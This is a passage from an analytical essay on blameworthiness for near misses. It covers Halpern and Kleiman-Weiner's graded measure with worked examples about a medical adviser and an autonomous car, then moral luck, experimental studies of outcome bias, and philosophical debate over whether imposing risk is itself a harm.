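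A large δ is not always enough for blame. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, yet we don't normally blame people for failing to sacrifice themselves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the score when the alternative would have required the agent to give up more.

To measure cost, they give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world, meaning every complete setting of the model's variables. The modeller then picks out some variables as *action-cost variables*. These describe features of the action itself, such as whether it is difficult, dangerous or distressing. The cost of an action, c(*a*), is the utility that the agent would expect to lose if these variables, and no others, were set to the values that *a* gives them. The degree of blameworthiness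 of *a* relative to *a′* is

δ × [N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)] / N,

where N is a number greater than the cost of any available action. (The explanation that follows the definition in the paper prints the two costs the wrong way round.) If the alternative costs no more than what the agent did, the fraction is 1 and there is no discount. The larger N is, the less cost matters. If Bob's death has a cost of 100 and doing nothing costs 0, his score is about .01 when N is 101 and .9 when N is 1,000.

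An agent usually has several alternatives, each with its own score. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest of these scores.

For the medical adviser, suppose that the treatments cost the adviser the same. Prescribing A then scores .55 − .10 = .45 and prescribing B scores .20. The car needs some invented costs. Let N be 10, and suppose that compared with speeding up, keeping its speed has an extra cost of 1 and stopping an extra cost of 9. Speeding up has two alternatives:

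- against keeping its speed, .004 × (10 − 1)/10 = .0036;
- against stopping, .005 × (10 − 9)/10 = .0005.

The degree of blameworthiness for speeding up is therefore .0036. The only safer alternative to keeping its speed is to stop, which would have cost 8 more, so the degree for keeping its speed is .001 × (10 − 8)/10 = .0002.

| Choice | Alternative that sets the score | Avoidable risk | Degree of blameworthiness |
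|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser prescribes A | C | .45 | .45 |
| Adviser prescribes B | C | .20 | .20 |
| Adviser prescribes C | none | 0 | 0 |
| Car keeps its speed | stopping | .001 | .0002 |
| Car speeds up | keeping its speed | .004 | .0036 |
| Car stops | none | 0 | 0 |
| Alice takes the taxi | none | 0 | 0 |
| Alice drives drunk | taxi | .04 | .04, ignoring the fare |

This one formula, which doesn't use a baseline, gives a sensible answer in both cases that led Gladyshev and colleagues to propose two definitions. The adviser gets substantial blame for A even though A is better than no treatment. The car gets almost none for driving on at a steady speed, because stopping would have been a lot of trouble for a small gain in safety.

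The graded view also avoids two of the problems with a fixed limit. First, a controller that chose a .9 risk of harm over a .03 risk scores .87 before costs, whether or not either risk was acceptable. Second, small risks still count. The vehicle that takes ten steps, each with a .02 risk of a collision that it could have avoided altogether, scores .02 for each step. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that an "action" can also be a strategy for a whole series of actions, and if the trip is treated as one such action, it scores about .18.

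The score depends on which outcome one asks about. In one of their examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die only with probability .2. An agent who doesn't pull the lever scores 0 for the five deaths, which the lever could not prevent, and .8 (before costs) for the sixth. This fits the way prosecutors choose charges, since each charge is for a particular result. But the agent also scores 0 for the outcome "somebody dies", so a careless description of the harm can hide the blame.

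### No harm required

Neither measure requires the harm to have occurred. In Chockler and Halpern's sum, condition AC1 still applies within each imagined situation, but the real situation does not have to be one of them. If a freak gust blows Suzy's rock off course and the bottle survives, her degree of blame is still 5/8, because it depends only on what she believed before she threw. The second measure uses only probabilities and costs from before the action, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it "purely prospective". Alice's drunk drive scores .04 whether or not she crashes. The score doesn't depend on her having driven, so she could calculate it beforehand, and a machine could do the same before it acts.

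The examples in both papers mostly concern harms that did happen, which may be why this feature has attracted little notice. In 2023 Gladyshev and colleagues wrote that existing formal approaches assume that the unsafe outcome occurred, although their paper cites both measures. They later qualified the claim, writing "often" in the abstract of *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* and "most" in their 2026 paper. The original claim is true of theories built on R1 to R3, and even of Beckers's graded theory, but not of these two measures, the older of which dates from 2004.

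### Causation and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, alongside actual causation and intention. They don't combine the three into a single verdict because they think it is unclear how to weigh intention and blameworthiness together.

Causation depends on the actual outcome, because the modified Halpern-Pearl test keeps AC1, which requires that the harm occurred. If moral responsibility for a harm requires all three parts, a near miss never involves moral responsibility for that harm, however high the degree of blameworthiness. Causation, the part missing from a near miss, is also the hardest to compute. A program can calculate blameworthiness in time polynomial in the number of situations and actions, but testing for causation is, as far as anyone knows, much harder in general.

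Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add intention because people can be highly blameworthy by this measure for side effects they did not want. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. The diversion raised that one person's probability of death from 0 to 1, so the degree of blameworthiness for the death is 1, yet most people approve of the choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that what they call "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible".

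The test for intention holds an outcome fixed at what the agent's action would have produced, whatever the agent does. If some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent was acting in order to affect that outcome. For example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, loses 200 if he himself goes to jail, and doesn't care what happens to Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus lives. Sibella's death is not part of his aim, because he would still plant the bomb if she were going to die anyway.

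The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if settled, would stop the agent from acting. If Louis gained 50 from each death, settling only one of them would not stop him, so the set must include both. To intend a particular result, an agent must also have thought it possible and preferred it to the other possible results. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong.

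An agent can intend a result that doesn't happen, as long as the result is possible. If Louis's bomb fails to go off, he still intended to kill Rufus and is as blameworthy as if it had gone off, although he hasn't caused Rufus's death. Alice never intended a crash, because she would have been happier to drive if a crash had been impossible. The definitions can therefore distinguish a failed attempt from a reckless act that turned out well, which none of the definitions based on risk alone can do.

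Intention also helps with a case adapted from Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith's death had a probability of 1 either way, and Jones's degree of blameworthiness for it is 0. If Black had a .9 chance of success, it is .1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, since nobody can be certain that such a backup would work. Many people will still think .1 is far too low for a poisoner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could answer that Jones also intended the death and caused it. But if the poison had failed, he would not have caused a death, and only his intention could be added to the .1.

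### Several decision-makers

The outcome of Alice's choice depends on chance, not on other agents, but the risk from a vehicle's choice usually depends on what other vehicles do. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) restate the measure for such cases. They use a *causal game*, which is a causal model where some variables are decisions and others record each agent's utility. A decision variable has no equation until an agent adopts a policy for it. The formula looks the same, with S in place of N, but the probabilities now depend on every agent's policy.

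In their example, one robot decides whether to move quickly, and a second robot patrols only if it sees the first moving quickly. Given these policies, the first robot has a 1/3 chance of breaking an item if it moves quickly and no chance if it does not. Moving slowly would not have lowered its expected utility, which is 2 either way, and its degree of blameworthiness for moving quickly is 1/3.

The two accounts also treat probabilities differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from one agent's beliefs, though an assessor may substitute the beliefs the agent should have had. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the structure of the game, and they suggest that this more objective view suits an arbiter or a system designer. They also propose assessing whole policies or groups of agents, measuring costs from more than one agent's point of view, and asking how a change in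 one agent's policy affects the others. If the change leaves a second agent with only one rational response, and that response does harm, the first agent may share the blame.

The causal-game version counts the agent's *whole* loss of expected utility as the cost of a decision, not only the part that comes from difficulty, danger and the like. Suppose that Louis's bomb is certain to kill Rufus and that Louis runs no risk of jail. If he left Rufus alive, he would lose the 100 units he hoped to gain. With S = 200, counting this loss as a cost halves his degree of blameworthiness for the murder, from 1 to .5. An agent that wants the harm more therefore gets a larger reduction in blame. In the original version, a modeller can avoid this by not counting the inheritance as an action-cost variable. The causal-game version would need a similar restriction.

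### Who sets N and the costs?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that parts of their account depend on judgement. The size of the discount is "somewhat subjective", N depends on the situation, and the choice of action-cost variables depends partly on the modeller. They add that real agents do not have complete probability and utility functions, and that people would be far from agreeing on which functions a reasonable person should have.

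The choice of N can change which alternative determines a score, as well as the score's size. With the costs used above, the car's score for speeding up comes from the comparison with keeping its speed when N is below 41, and from the comparison with stopping when N is above 41. At N = 1,000, speeding up scores about .005. Keeping its speed scores about .001, which is five times its score at N = 10. The meaning of N also depends on the units of utility. If all the utilities are multiplied by ten and N stays the same, costs count for ten times as much.

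Requiring N to exceed every available cost creates another problem. Suppose that the car's designers add a fourth option, an emergency manoeuvre that wrecks the car at a cost of 999. N must now be at least 1,000 or so, and the discount for ordinary inconvenience almost disappears. The car becomes about five times as blameworthy for keeping its speed because it has acquired an option that nobody would want it to use. The requirement also prevents cost from ever reducing Bob's score to exactly 0. Both problems go away if N can be any positive number and the discount factor is 0 whenever the extra cost is N or more. N would then be the highest extra cost that anyone could fairly expect the agent to bear.

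Defenders of the measure can also point out that many of its results do not depend on N. N makes no difference when the alternatives cost the same, as with the treatments. In the car example, for every N that the definition allows, speeding up scores more than four times as high as keeping the same speed. An assessor who reports results for a range of values of N will often find that the choices stay in the same order. When the order does change, the disagreement is about how much inconvenience safety is worth, which people would have to settle under any theory that takes costs into account.

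### Can an agent buy off blame?

Because the costs are the agent's own, two agents who take the same risk can get different scores. Suppose N is 10 and waiting for a taxi would cost Alice 2. She then scores .04 × .8 = .032 for driving drunk. Someone in a great hurry, for whom the wait would cost 8, scores .008 for an identical drive. Being in a hurry is sometimes a good excuse, for instance on the way to a hospital, but impatience alone should not lower the score.

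Wealth can raise or lower blame, depending on how the assessor measures costs. If costs are measured in utility, a rich driver who refuses to pay for a taxi has less of an excuse than a poor one, because the fare means less to the rich driver. If they are measured in money, a person or company with high hourly earnings loses more from each delay, and so is blamed less for risks that save time. The problem is worse with machines, because a developer writes the utility function. A company could make its cars look less blameworthy by writing a function that heavily penalizes delay.

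The obvious remedy is to use standard costs instead of the agent's own. A regulator could decide that ten minutes' delay counts the same for everybody, that danger to the agent's life counts heavily, and that lost profit doesn't count. This needs no new mathematics, because the formula works with any utility function. But the score would then measure how far the agent fell short of a public standard, instead of how hard the safer choice would have been for that agent. That seems right for a company's vehicles, but it may be too harsh for Bob, or for someone with a phobia who can't face the safer route.

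### Small chances of catastrophe

The formula includes the probability of the harm but not its size. Suppose a plant operator skips a check, adding a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that would kill 10,000 people, and a driver parks carelessly, adding a .01 chance of denting a bumper. If avoiding either risk would have cost nothing, the operator scores .000001 and the driver .01. If these scores measure how much blame each deserves, the driver deserves ten thousand times as much as the operator. Raising N does not help, because it can at most remove the discount for cost, which leaves the score equal to the avoidable risk.

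A defender can reply that the two numbers are not meant to be compared. One measures blameworthiness for 10,000 deaths and the other for a dented bumper, just as the law has separate offences for endangering people and damaging property. This is a fair reading of the definition, which always specifies an outcome. But on this reading, an investigator with limited time cannot use the numbers to decide which of the two near misses to pursue.

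One could instead multiply each score by the severity of the harm. The operator's lapse would then amount to .01 avoidable expected deaths, which is clearly worse than a hundredth of a dented bumper. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already have a utility function on worlds that could supply the severities, though they use it only for costs and intention. The result would no longer be a degree between 0 and 1. Any error in the estimate of a very small probability would also carry over to the score. If the true chance of an explosion was one in a hundred thousand, the operator's score should have been ten times as high, and near misses of this kind are usually too rare for anyone to check the estimate.

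## Does luck in the outcome change how much blame is due?

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, Alice's drunk driving scores .04 whether she gets home safely or kills somebody. Courts treat these two outcomes very differently. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar, drive off drunk and lose control of their cars on slick roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to 15 years in prison.

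Both men made the same choice and differ only in outcome luck, the part of a result that chance decides after someone has chosen. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) describes the puzzle as a conflict between two ideas. The *Control Principle* holds that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control. The *Difference Intuition* is that a driver who kills somebody is more to blame, or acted worse, than an equally reckless driver who does not. Neither driver controlled whether a child was in the road, so it seems we have to reject one of the two ideas.

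### Nagel, Williams and Zimmerman

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel argued that we constantly judge people for things that depend partly on chance. In one of his examples, a parent who carelessly left a baby in a filling bath runs back upstairs. The parent has done something awful if the baby has drowned, but has merely been careless if it has not.

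Luck seems to affect blame only where there was some fault to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes two drivers who both take every precaution. A dog runs in front of one car and dies. The drivers may react differently, but we are reluctant to blame one more than the other.

Nagel thought that applying the Control Principle consistently would leave almost nothing to judge, because chance also affects which situations people face and what characters they have. He still found the principle hard to give up, and did not conclude that it is simply a mistake.

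Williams was more interested in how agents see their own actions. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he didn't. His regret shows that a result can change what a person has to live with, and perhaps what he owes the family, without making him more blameworthy.

Michael Zimmerman defends the Control Principle with a distinction of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a successful murderer and one who tries and fails can be equally blameworthy, although only the successful one is responsible for a death. On this view, luck affects the *scope* of blame, meaning what a person is to blame for, but not its *degree*. Peter is therefore no more blameworthy than Hal, even though only Peter is to blame for a death.

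Combining two kinds of formal account can express this. R1 to R3 and the Halpern-Pearl test can determine the scope, because they link agents to particular outcomes that occurred, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can determine the degree. Beckers's definition fits less well, because its degree of responsibility is 0 when there is no harm.

*In Defense of Moral Luck* (Hartman, 2017) argues the opposite, that luck in results, circumstances and character can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. It is hard to accept some of these kinds of luck and reject others. Suppose that Alice would have driven home drunk, but a friend happened to offer her a lift before she had to decide. If luck after a choice can't affect her blame, it is not obvious why luck in whether she faces the choice should. Zimmerman accepts the consequence that she is just as blameworthy as if she had driven, even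 though there is nothing she is to blame *for*.

Few people would go that far, and the formal accounts of near misses do not. Blame in these accounts is for choices, so an Alice who never chose to drive gets none. It is sensible to stop there, because a choice is the agent's own doing in a way that a friend's offer is not, but that premise doesn't follow from the Control Principle alone.

### Lewis's penal lottery

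If Hal and Peter are equally blameworthy, it seems unjust for one to get a fine and the other years in prison. The philosopher David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) tries to show that this difference might not be unjust. It imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill and equally without excuse. One succeeds and the other fails, purely by luck.

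Course notes from Pomona College divide Lewis's argument into two stages. It begins with an open lottery in which courts give everyone convicted of trying to kill the same chance of a heavy sentence, and otherwise impose a light one. The sentences would differ, but Lewis suggests that the courts would still have treated the criminals alike, because the punishment is exposure to the lottery and all of them get the same exposure.

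The second stage is the claim that existing practice already amounts to such a lottery. A criminal enters it by firing a gun. Whether the bullet hits is a matter of chance, and the sentence depends on the result, so the court doesn't need to draw lots.

A lottery of this kind can match punishment to risk without anyone having to estimate the risk. If the sentence is *s* when nobody is hurt and *S* when somebody dies, a person who creates a risk *r* of death faces an expected sentence of *s* + *r*(*S* − *s*). For example, if the sentence is zero for a safe arrival and ten years for a death, the expected sentence is half a year for a driver with a .05 chance of killing somebody and a tenth of a year for a driver with a .01 chance.

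This works only if the sentence for a death is fixed. Beckers's degree of responsibility already grows with the risk, so making sentences proportional to it would count the risk twice. If the agent had a completely safe alternative, doubling the risk would quadruple the expected sentence.

Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* includes the objection that equal risks still lead to unequal punishments, because only the loser serves the extra years. One reply is that people who lose money in an ordinary lottery can't complain that it was unfair, since they chose to buy a ticket. This reply works better for Dee and Dum, who meant to kill, than for a drunk driver who never thought of the drive as a gamble with his own freedom. Lewis seems to have been undecided. Anyone who would object to a judge rolling dice in court should probably also object to punishing by outcome, which is a disguised lottery.

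Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies a difference in punishment, not in blame. Lewis needs the lottery because he sees nothing in the two men's conduct that justifies treating one more harshly.

### Good decisions with bad results

Philosophers on both sides appeal to people's ordinary judgements, which psychologists have tested. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, looked for cases in which a result influenced people's judgement of a decision although it gave them no relevant information. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision .85 on average if the man survived and −.05 if he died, although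 they knew the odds in both versions. Across 140 such pairs of ratings, they rated the version with the successful outcome higher in 44%, lower in 9% and the same in the rest.

The same thing happened with simple gambles, where skill could not have affected the outcome. In another experiment, 111 students imagined a partner who twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 each at stake. Of the 56 whose partner won both times, 18 became more willing to let the partner choose again and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 whose partner lost, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

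Many of the students said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey used ratings only from these students, and outcomes still affected the ratings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected ratings.

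Baron and Hershey point out that it can be reasonable to take results into account, because a result can be evidence of what the agent did or knew. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a driver was sober, with a .01 risk of a crash, or drunk, with a .05 risk. After a crash, the probability that the driver was drunk rises from .50 to .83. After a safe arrival, it falls only to .49. A crash is therefore much stronger evidence of recklessness than a safe arrival is of care. Baron and Hershey's students did not have this justification for considering results, because they already knew the risks. The same is true of anyone who uses a formal model in which the probabilities are given.

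These experiments concern the quality of decisions, which is different from blame. A person might think a physician decided well and still hold her responsible for a death, or think a driver decided terribly and see no reason to punish him.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman's experiments separate these judgements. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman varied seven other stories in the same way. Different groups of 160 people answered different questions about the stories. The table shows how much of the variation in the answers each factor explained.

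| Question | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

If Jenny tries to burn her partner but the partner lets go in time, people think her act is almost as wrong as if she had succeeded, but they blame and punish her noticeably less. Even for blame and punishment, though, what she believed matters more than what happened. *Mental states*, a 2026 review by Kupfer and colleagues, still relies on these results for the claim that people judge wrongness mainly by the agent's state of mind.

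Cushman concludes that people judge in two ways: they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, or they start from an act and consider what the agent was thinking. He tested this with a story about two runners. Brown believes that his rival Smith has a deadly allergy to poppy seeds and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith isn't allergic to them. In one version Smith is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, to which he is allergic.

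Brown does the same thing in both versions and harms nobody in either. Yet in a sample of 400 people, 34.5% gave him no prison sentence when Smith died of the hazelnuts, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample of 200, the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman calls this "blame blocking". A death makes people look for its cause, and some lose interest in punishing Brown once they see that he didn't cause it.

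None of the formal accounts supports this difference, assuming that Brown could not have kept Smith from the hazelnuts. Under the accounts based on belief, Brown's blame is the same in both versions because his beliefs are the same. He is not responsible in either version under the accounts based on the harm or the true risk. This is a warning for investigators, who may overlook one agent's near miss because a different agent caused the accident they are investigating.

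Cushman's agents believe either that they will do harm or that they will not. Alice believes neither, since she knows that she will probably get home safely. Her case is closer to those in experiments on carelessness.

### Danger without harm

*Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck* (Young, Nichols and Saxe, 2010) points out that most examples of moral luck change both the outcome and whether the agent's belief was true. In its main example, Mitch leaves his two-year-old son beside a bath to answer the phone, believing that the boy will stay put. If the boy climbs in and drowns instead of staying put, the outcome is worse, but Mitch's belief is also false. To separate the two, the paper adds a version in which the boy climbs in and Mitch finds him happily taking a bath. The paper calls this Mitch "extra lucky". This version is a near miss in the full sense, because the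 boy was in danger but was not harmed.

They gave 54 stories of this kind to 19 adults in a brain scanner, most of whose scans they analysed, and to a separate group of 42 students. In both groups, people blamed the extra lucky agent more than the one whose belief was true, although neither had done any harm. This difference was larger than the further increase in blame when the child drowned, significantly so in the scanner group (p = .004) but not among the students (p = .07). The harm itself also increased blame in both groups. In the scanner group, this increase was clearest when the agent had a bad reason for his belief, such as trusting a child who never does what he is told.

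This is good evidence that people blame agents for near misses, but it is hard to reconcile with most formal accounts of near misses. Mitch takes the same risk when he leaves the room whether or not his son then climbs into the bath. If blame depends on the risk at that moment, he cannot be more to blame for the near miss than for the uneventful phone call. Measuring the risk later, as RSS does by checking whether a dangerous situation arose, would still make blame depend on luck, only at an earlier stage, because whether the boy climbs in is also partly luck from Mitch's point of view.

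Young and colleagues argue that people assign extra blame when harm occurs because they consider a belief less justified if it turned out to be false, even when the agent had the same reason for holding it. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is legitimate.

### Judging the two cases side by side

In most of these studies, no participant saw the lucky and unlucky versions of a story together. The philosophical puzzle is about comparing the two, so Kneer and Machery had some participants read one version and others read both. In their version of the bath story, Anna's son drowns, while Beth's son stays beside the tub. 196 participants read about only one of the mothers, and 95 read about both. Kneer and Machery then repeated the experiment with a toymaker who uses paint from a supplier with a history of lead problems and does not test it. Either three children die, or the paint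 turns out to contain no lead. In this experiment, 254 people read one version and 320 read both.

For people who saw only one version, the table gives the effect of the harm as the difference between the average answers divided by their typical spread. It also gives the share of people who, after reading both versions, rated the two agents exactly the same.

| Judgement | Effect of harm, one version (bath; toys) | Same rating, both versions (bath; toys) |
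|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | .44; .36 | 89%; 89% |
| Blameworthiness | .39; .33 | 87%; 83% |
| Permissibility | not significant | 96%; 90% |
| Deserved punishment | .79; 1.07 | 64%; 55% |

People who see only the drowning judge the mother more harshly, but when people see both cases, the great majority find the mothers equally blameworthy. Kneer and Machery attribute much of the difference in single cases to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. In a further study of 566 people, those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read about the safe child. Those who read about the drowning were also more inclined to say that the mother should have seen the danger. Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise asked 300 people to judge a man for killing a supposed intruder, and found that perceived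 negligence influenced their judgments much more than the outcome did.

Kneer and Machery conclude that hardly any puzzle is left, because most people do not share the Difference Intuition on reflection. However, participants always read the unlucky case before the lucky one and rated the agents in that order, so some may have given the second agent the same rating just to be consistent. Another result partly addresses this concern. When Kneer and Machery asked 89 people outright whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, 87% agreed and 60% agreed completely.

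Neither story contains a near miss in the full sense, because Beth's son never got into the water and the lucky toymaker's paint was harmless. The agents therefore differ in whether the danger arose as well as in whether anyone died. This strengthens their result, because if most people find even these agents equally blameworthy, they would presumably also find the agents in a drowning and a near miss equally blameworthy.

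Punishment is different, because between a third and a half of the people who compared the cases wanted a harsher punishment for the unlucky agent. Hindsight bias explained only part of the effect of harm on punishment. *Nautilus' How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes a study by Heather Lench and colleagues about a man who throws a brick from a bridge onto a motorway and cannot see where it lands. People recommended a harsher punishment if the brick hurt someone, but became more lenient after imagining how it might not have.

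Cushman agrees with Kneer and Machery that judgments of wrongness depend little on the outcome and judgments of punishment depend on it more. They disagree about blame, which resembled punishment in Cushman's data and wrongness in Kneer and Machery's. The difference may come from the wording, since Cushman asked how much "blame" the agent deserves, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the agent is. Kneer and Machery credit Cushman with pointing this out and mention unpublished findings that "blame" is more sensitive to outcomes than "blameworthy". Perhaps people hear "blame" as something one does to a person afterwards, like punishment, and "blameworthy" as a description of the person's fault. Anyone who builds a formal theory has to decide which of the two it should capture.

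### When a machine is involved

Most research on blame and machines is about who gets blamed after a harm. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people on driving, medical and military cases in which a human and a machine, acting independently, both contributed to a harmful outcome. People blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that conformed to one, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one agent was associated with less blame for the other.

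If people judge machines by the norms they break, they should also find fault with a self-driving car that follows too closely, even if the car in front never brakes. Meier and colleagues studied harms that occurred, so their results don't test this prediction, and Cushman's results suggest that people would assign less blame for the same violation if it caused no harm.

A harm may also affect judgements of a machine less than judgements of the people behind it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. Considerations of harmfulness increased blame for the designers and users of an AI system but had little or no effect on blame for the system itself, which depended on whether people thought that blaming a machine was a suitable response at all. If the same pattern holds for near misses, a lucky outcome reduces blame mainly for designers and users.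 Researchers could test this by describing the same risky choice by a machine with and without a resulting harm, and asking separately how much blame the machine, its designers and its users deserve.

### From how people judge to how they should

Judgements of wrongness, and judgements of blameworthiness made by comparing cases, come closest to the formal accounts that assess only the choice, whether by a fixed limit, by comparison with safer options or by degrees. Among these accounts, those based on the agent's beliefs fit Cushman's data on near misses best, because belief was the strongest influence on all four judgements when he varied whether any harm occurred. When harm always occurred and he varied whether the agent caused it, causation explained more of the variation in blame than belief did (56% against 25%).

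People's judgments about punishment fit neither family of accounts. Under R1, someone who tries to do harm and fails would deserve nothing for the harm, but Cushman's participants punished such people. A measure based only on the choice would punish success and failure equally, but participants punished them differently. Cushman also found that the effects of harm and belief mostly add up. Harm increased punishment by about the same amount whatever the agent believed, and believing that the act would cause harm increased it even when no one was hurt. Beckers's definition, which requires a harm, does not have this additive structure. A closer match would be a score for the choice plus a separate amount for any harm the agent caused.

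A formula that matched these answers perfectly would still only describe them. Baron and Hershey's students judged by results while saying that they should not, so their answers are weak support for outcome-based judgement. Judgements that people endorse on reflection are better evidence, but they can also be wrong, and Kneer and Machery's participants were all in the United States. Answers about punishment also do not settle who is more to blame, because people may want a harsher sentence to deter others or for the sake of the victim's family.

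The experiments matter to arguments that use common opinion as a premise. Kneer and Machery cite Williams's view that our idea of morality would have to change if most people shared the Difference Intuition. If most people abandon that intuition once they see the two drivers side by side, this challenge is much weaker. That doesn't make the Control Principle true, and someone who believes that Peter is more blameworthy than Hal can still argue for that view, but they can't assume that everybody agrees.

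## Is imposing a risk a wrong in itself? Philosophy and law

Anyone who blames a lucky drunk driver as much as an unlucky one has to explain what the lucky driver did wrong, since nobody got hurt. This is hardest when the person in danger never finds out. Rowe describes such a case in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* Beth drinks too much, drives home and narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. He is neither hurt nor frightened. Philosophers call this a *pure risk*, a risk that does not lead to the harm and that the victim does not know about.

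On what one might call the *harm view*, Beth harmed Adam by putting him at risk, a harm separate from the injury he escaped. On the *wronging view*, she wronged him without harming him, perhaps by violating a right of his. On the *derivative view*, the risk matters only because it reveals something bad about Beth or because driving of this kind tends to injure people.

*‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen, 2022) rejects the harm view, or at most accepts it for a small range of cases, but explains why it would be convenient. In the paper's example, Shooter plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, and no bullet is fired. Many theories let the state restrict people only to prevent harm to others, measure the importance of a right by the harm of violating it, or limit defensive force to what is proportionate to the harm averted. These theories apply directly to Shooter if risk is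 a harm. Otherwise, each needs some addition to explain why anyone may stop her.

### Is being at risk a harm?

Rowe and the philosophers he criticises accept Joel Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, but they disagree about whether a pure risk sets back any interest.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, uses preferences to argue that being put at risk makes people worse off. Passengers on a plane with a neglected engine would prefer to be on a kind of plane that crashes less often. That preference is frustrated during the flight, so they are worse off even if they land safely. But this argument doesn't cover a newborn baby, who has no such preference, or a thrill-seeker, who may prefer the danger. If risk means a relative frequency, its size is also unclear, because the same passenger belongs both to the group of people who fly with neglected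 engines, many of whom may die, and to the group who fly on Thursdays, few of whom do.

Another difficulty is whether the theory should use people's actual preferences or the ones they would have if fully informed. Actual preferences may rest on mistakes. Fully informed passengers would know that the plane was going to land safely, so they would have no risk to object to. Bowen avoids both problems by considering what passengers would prefer if they knew everything about the engine but not how the flight would end.

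Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that risk matters morally because of its effect on autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Oberdiek holds that people need a range of acceptable options to direct their own lives. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from someone who doesn't know about the trap. Similarly, Adam could not have safely stepped off the pavement as Beth swerved past.

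Oberdiek concedes that some risks leave autonomy intact, such as a trap in a remote forest that a city dweller never visits. The account also ranks some risks oddly. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, compares aiming a gun at someone in a chair with setting up a device that will kill him if he moves. The device removes every option except sitting still, but if he means to sit still anyway, a gun about to be fired threatens him more. The account also has trouble with differences in probability. A trap that works half the time and one that works once in 200 both make a path unsafe, but the first is a hundred times as dangerous.

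The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects to the harm view in general. As Placani (2017) explains in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Perry distinguishes core interests, such as life, health and dignity, from interests that derive from them. He holds that only a setback to a core interest is a harm. Adam's interest in not being put at risk derives from his interest in not being injured, so on Perry's view a setback to it is not a harm.

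Placani replies that some risks do set back a core interest, namely dignity. Someone who shoots at a person treats that person as a target, whether or not the bullet hits. This argument applies even to a victim in a coma, who has no options to lose. One worry is that a gunshot victim would suffer two harms, the risk and the wound. Placani argues that if the bullet hits, the harm of the wound includes the harm of the risk, much as a plant includes the seed it grew from.

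Rowe doubts that the risk contributes anything here. Suppose Beth loads one chamber of a six-shooter, aims at Adam without his noticing and pulls the trigger, but the cartridge she loaded is a blank. Her act affronts his dignity as much as if the cartridge had been live, yet he had no chance of being shot. If he suffered a harm, it came from her act, not from any risk. Placani's argument also helps little with drunk driving, because it concerns people who aim to cause harm. Placani allows that reckless risks can damage dignity too, but doesn't work out which ones do.

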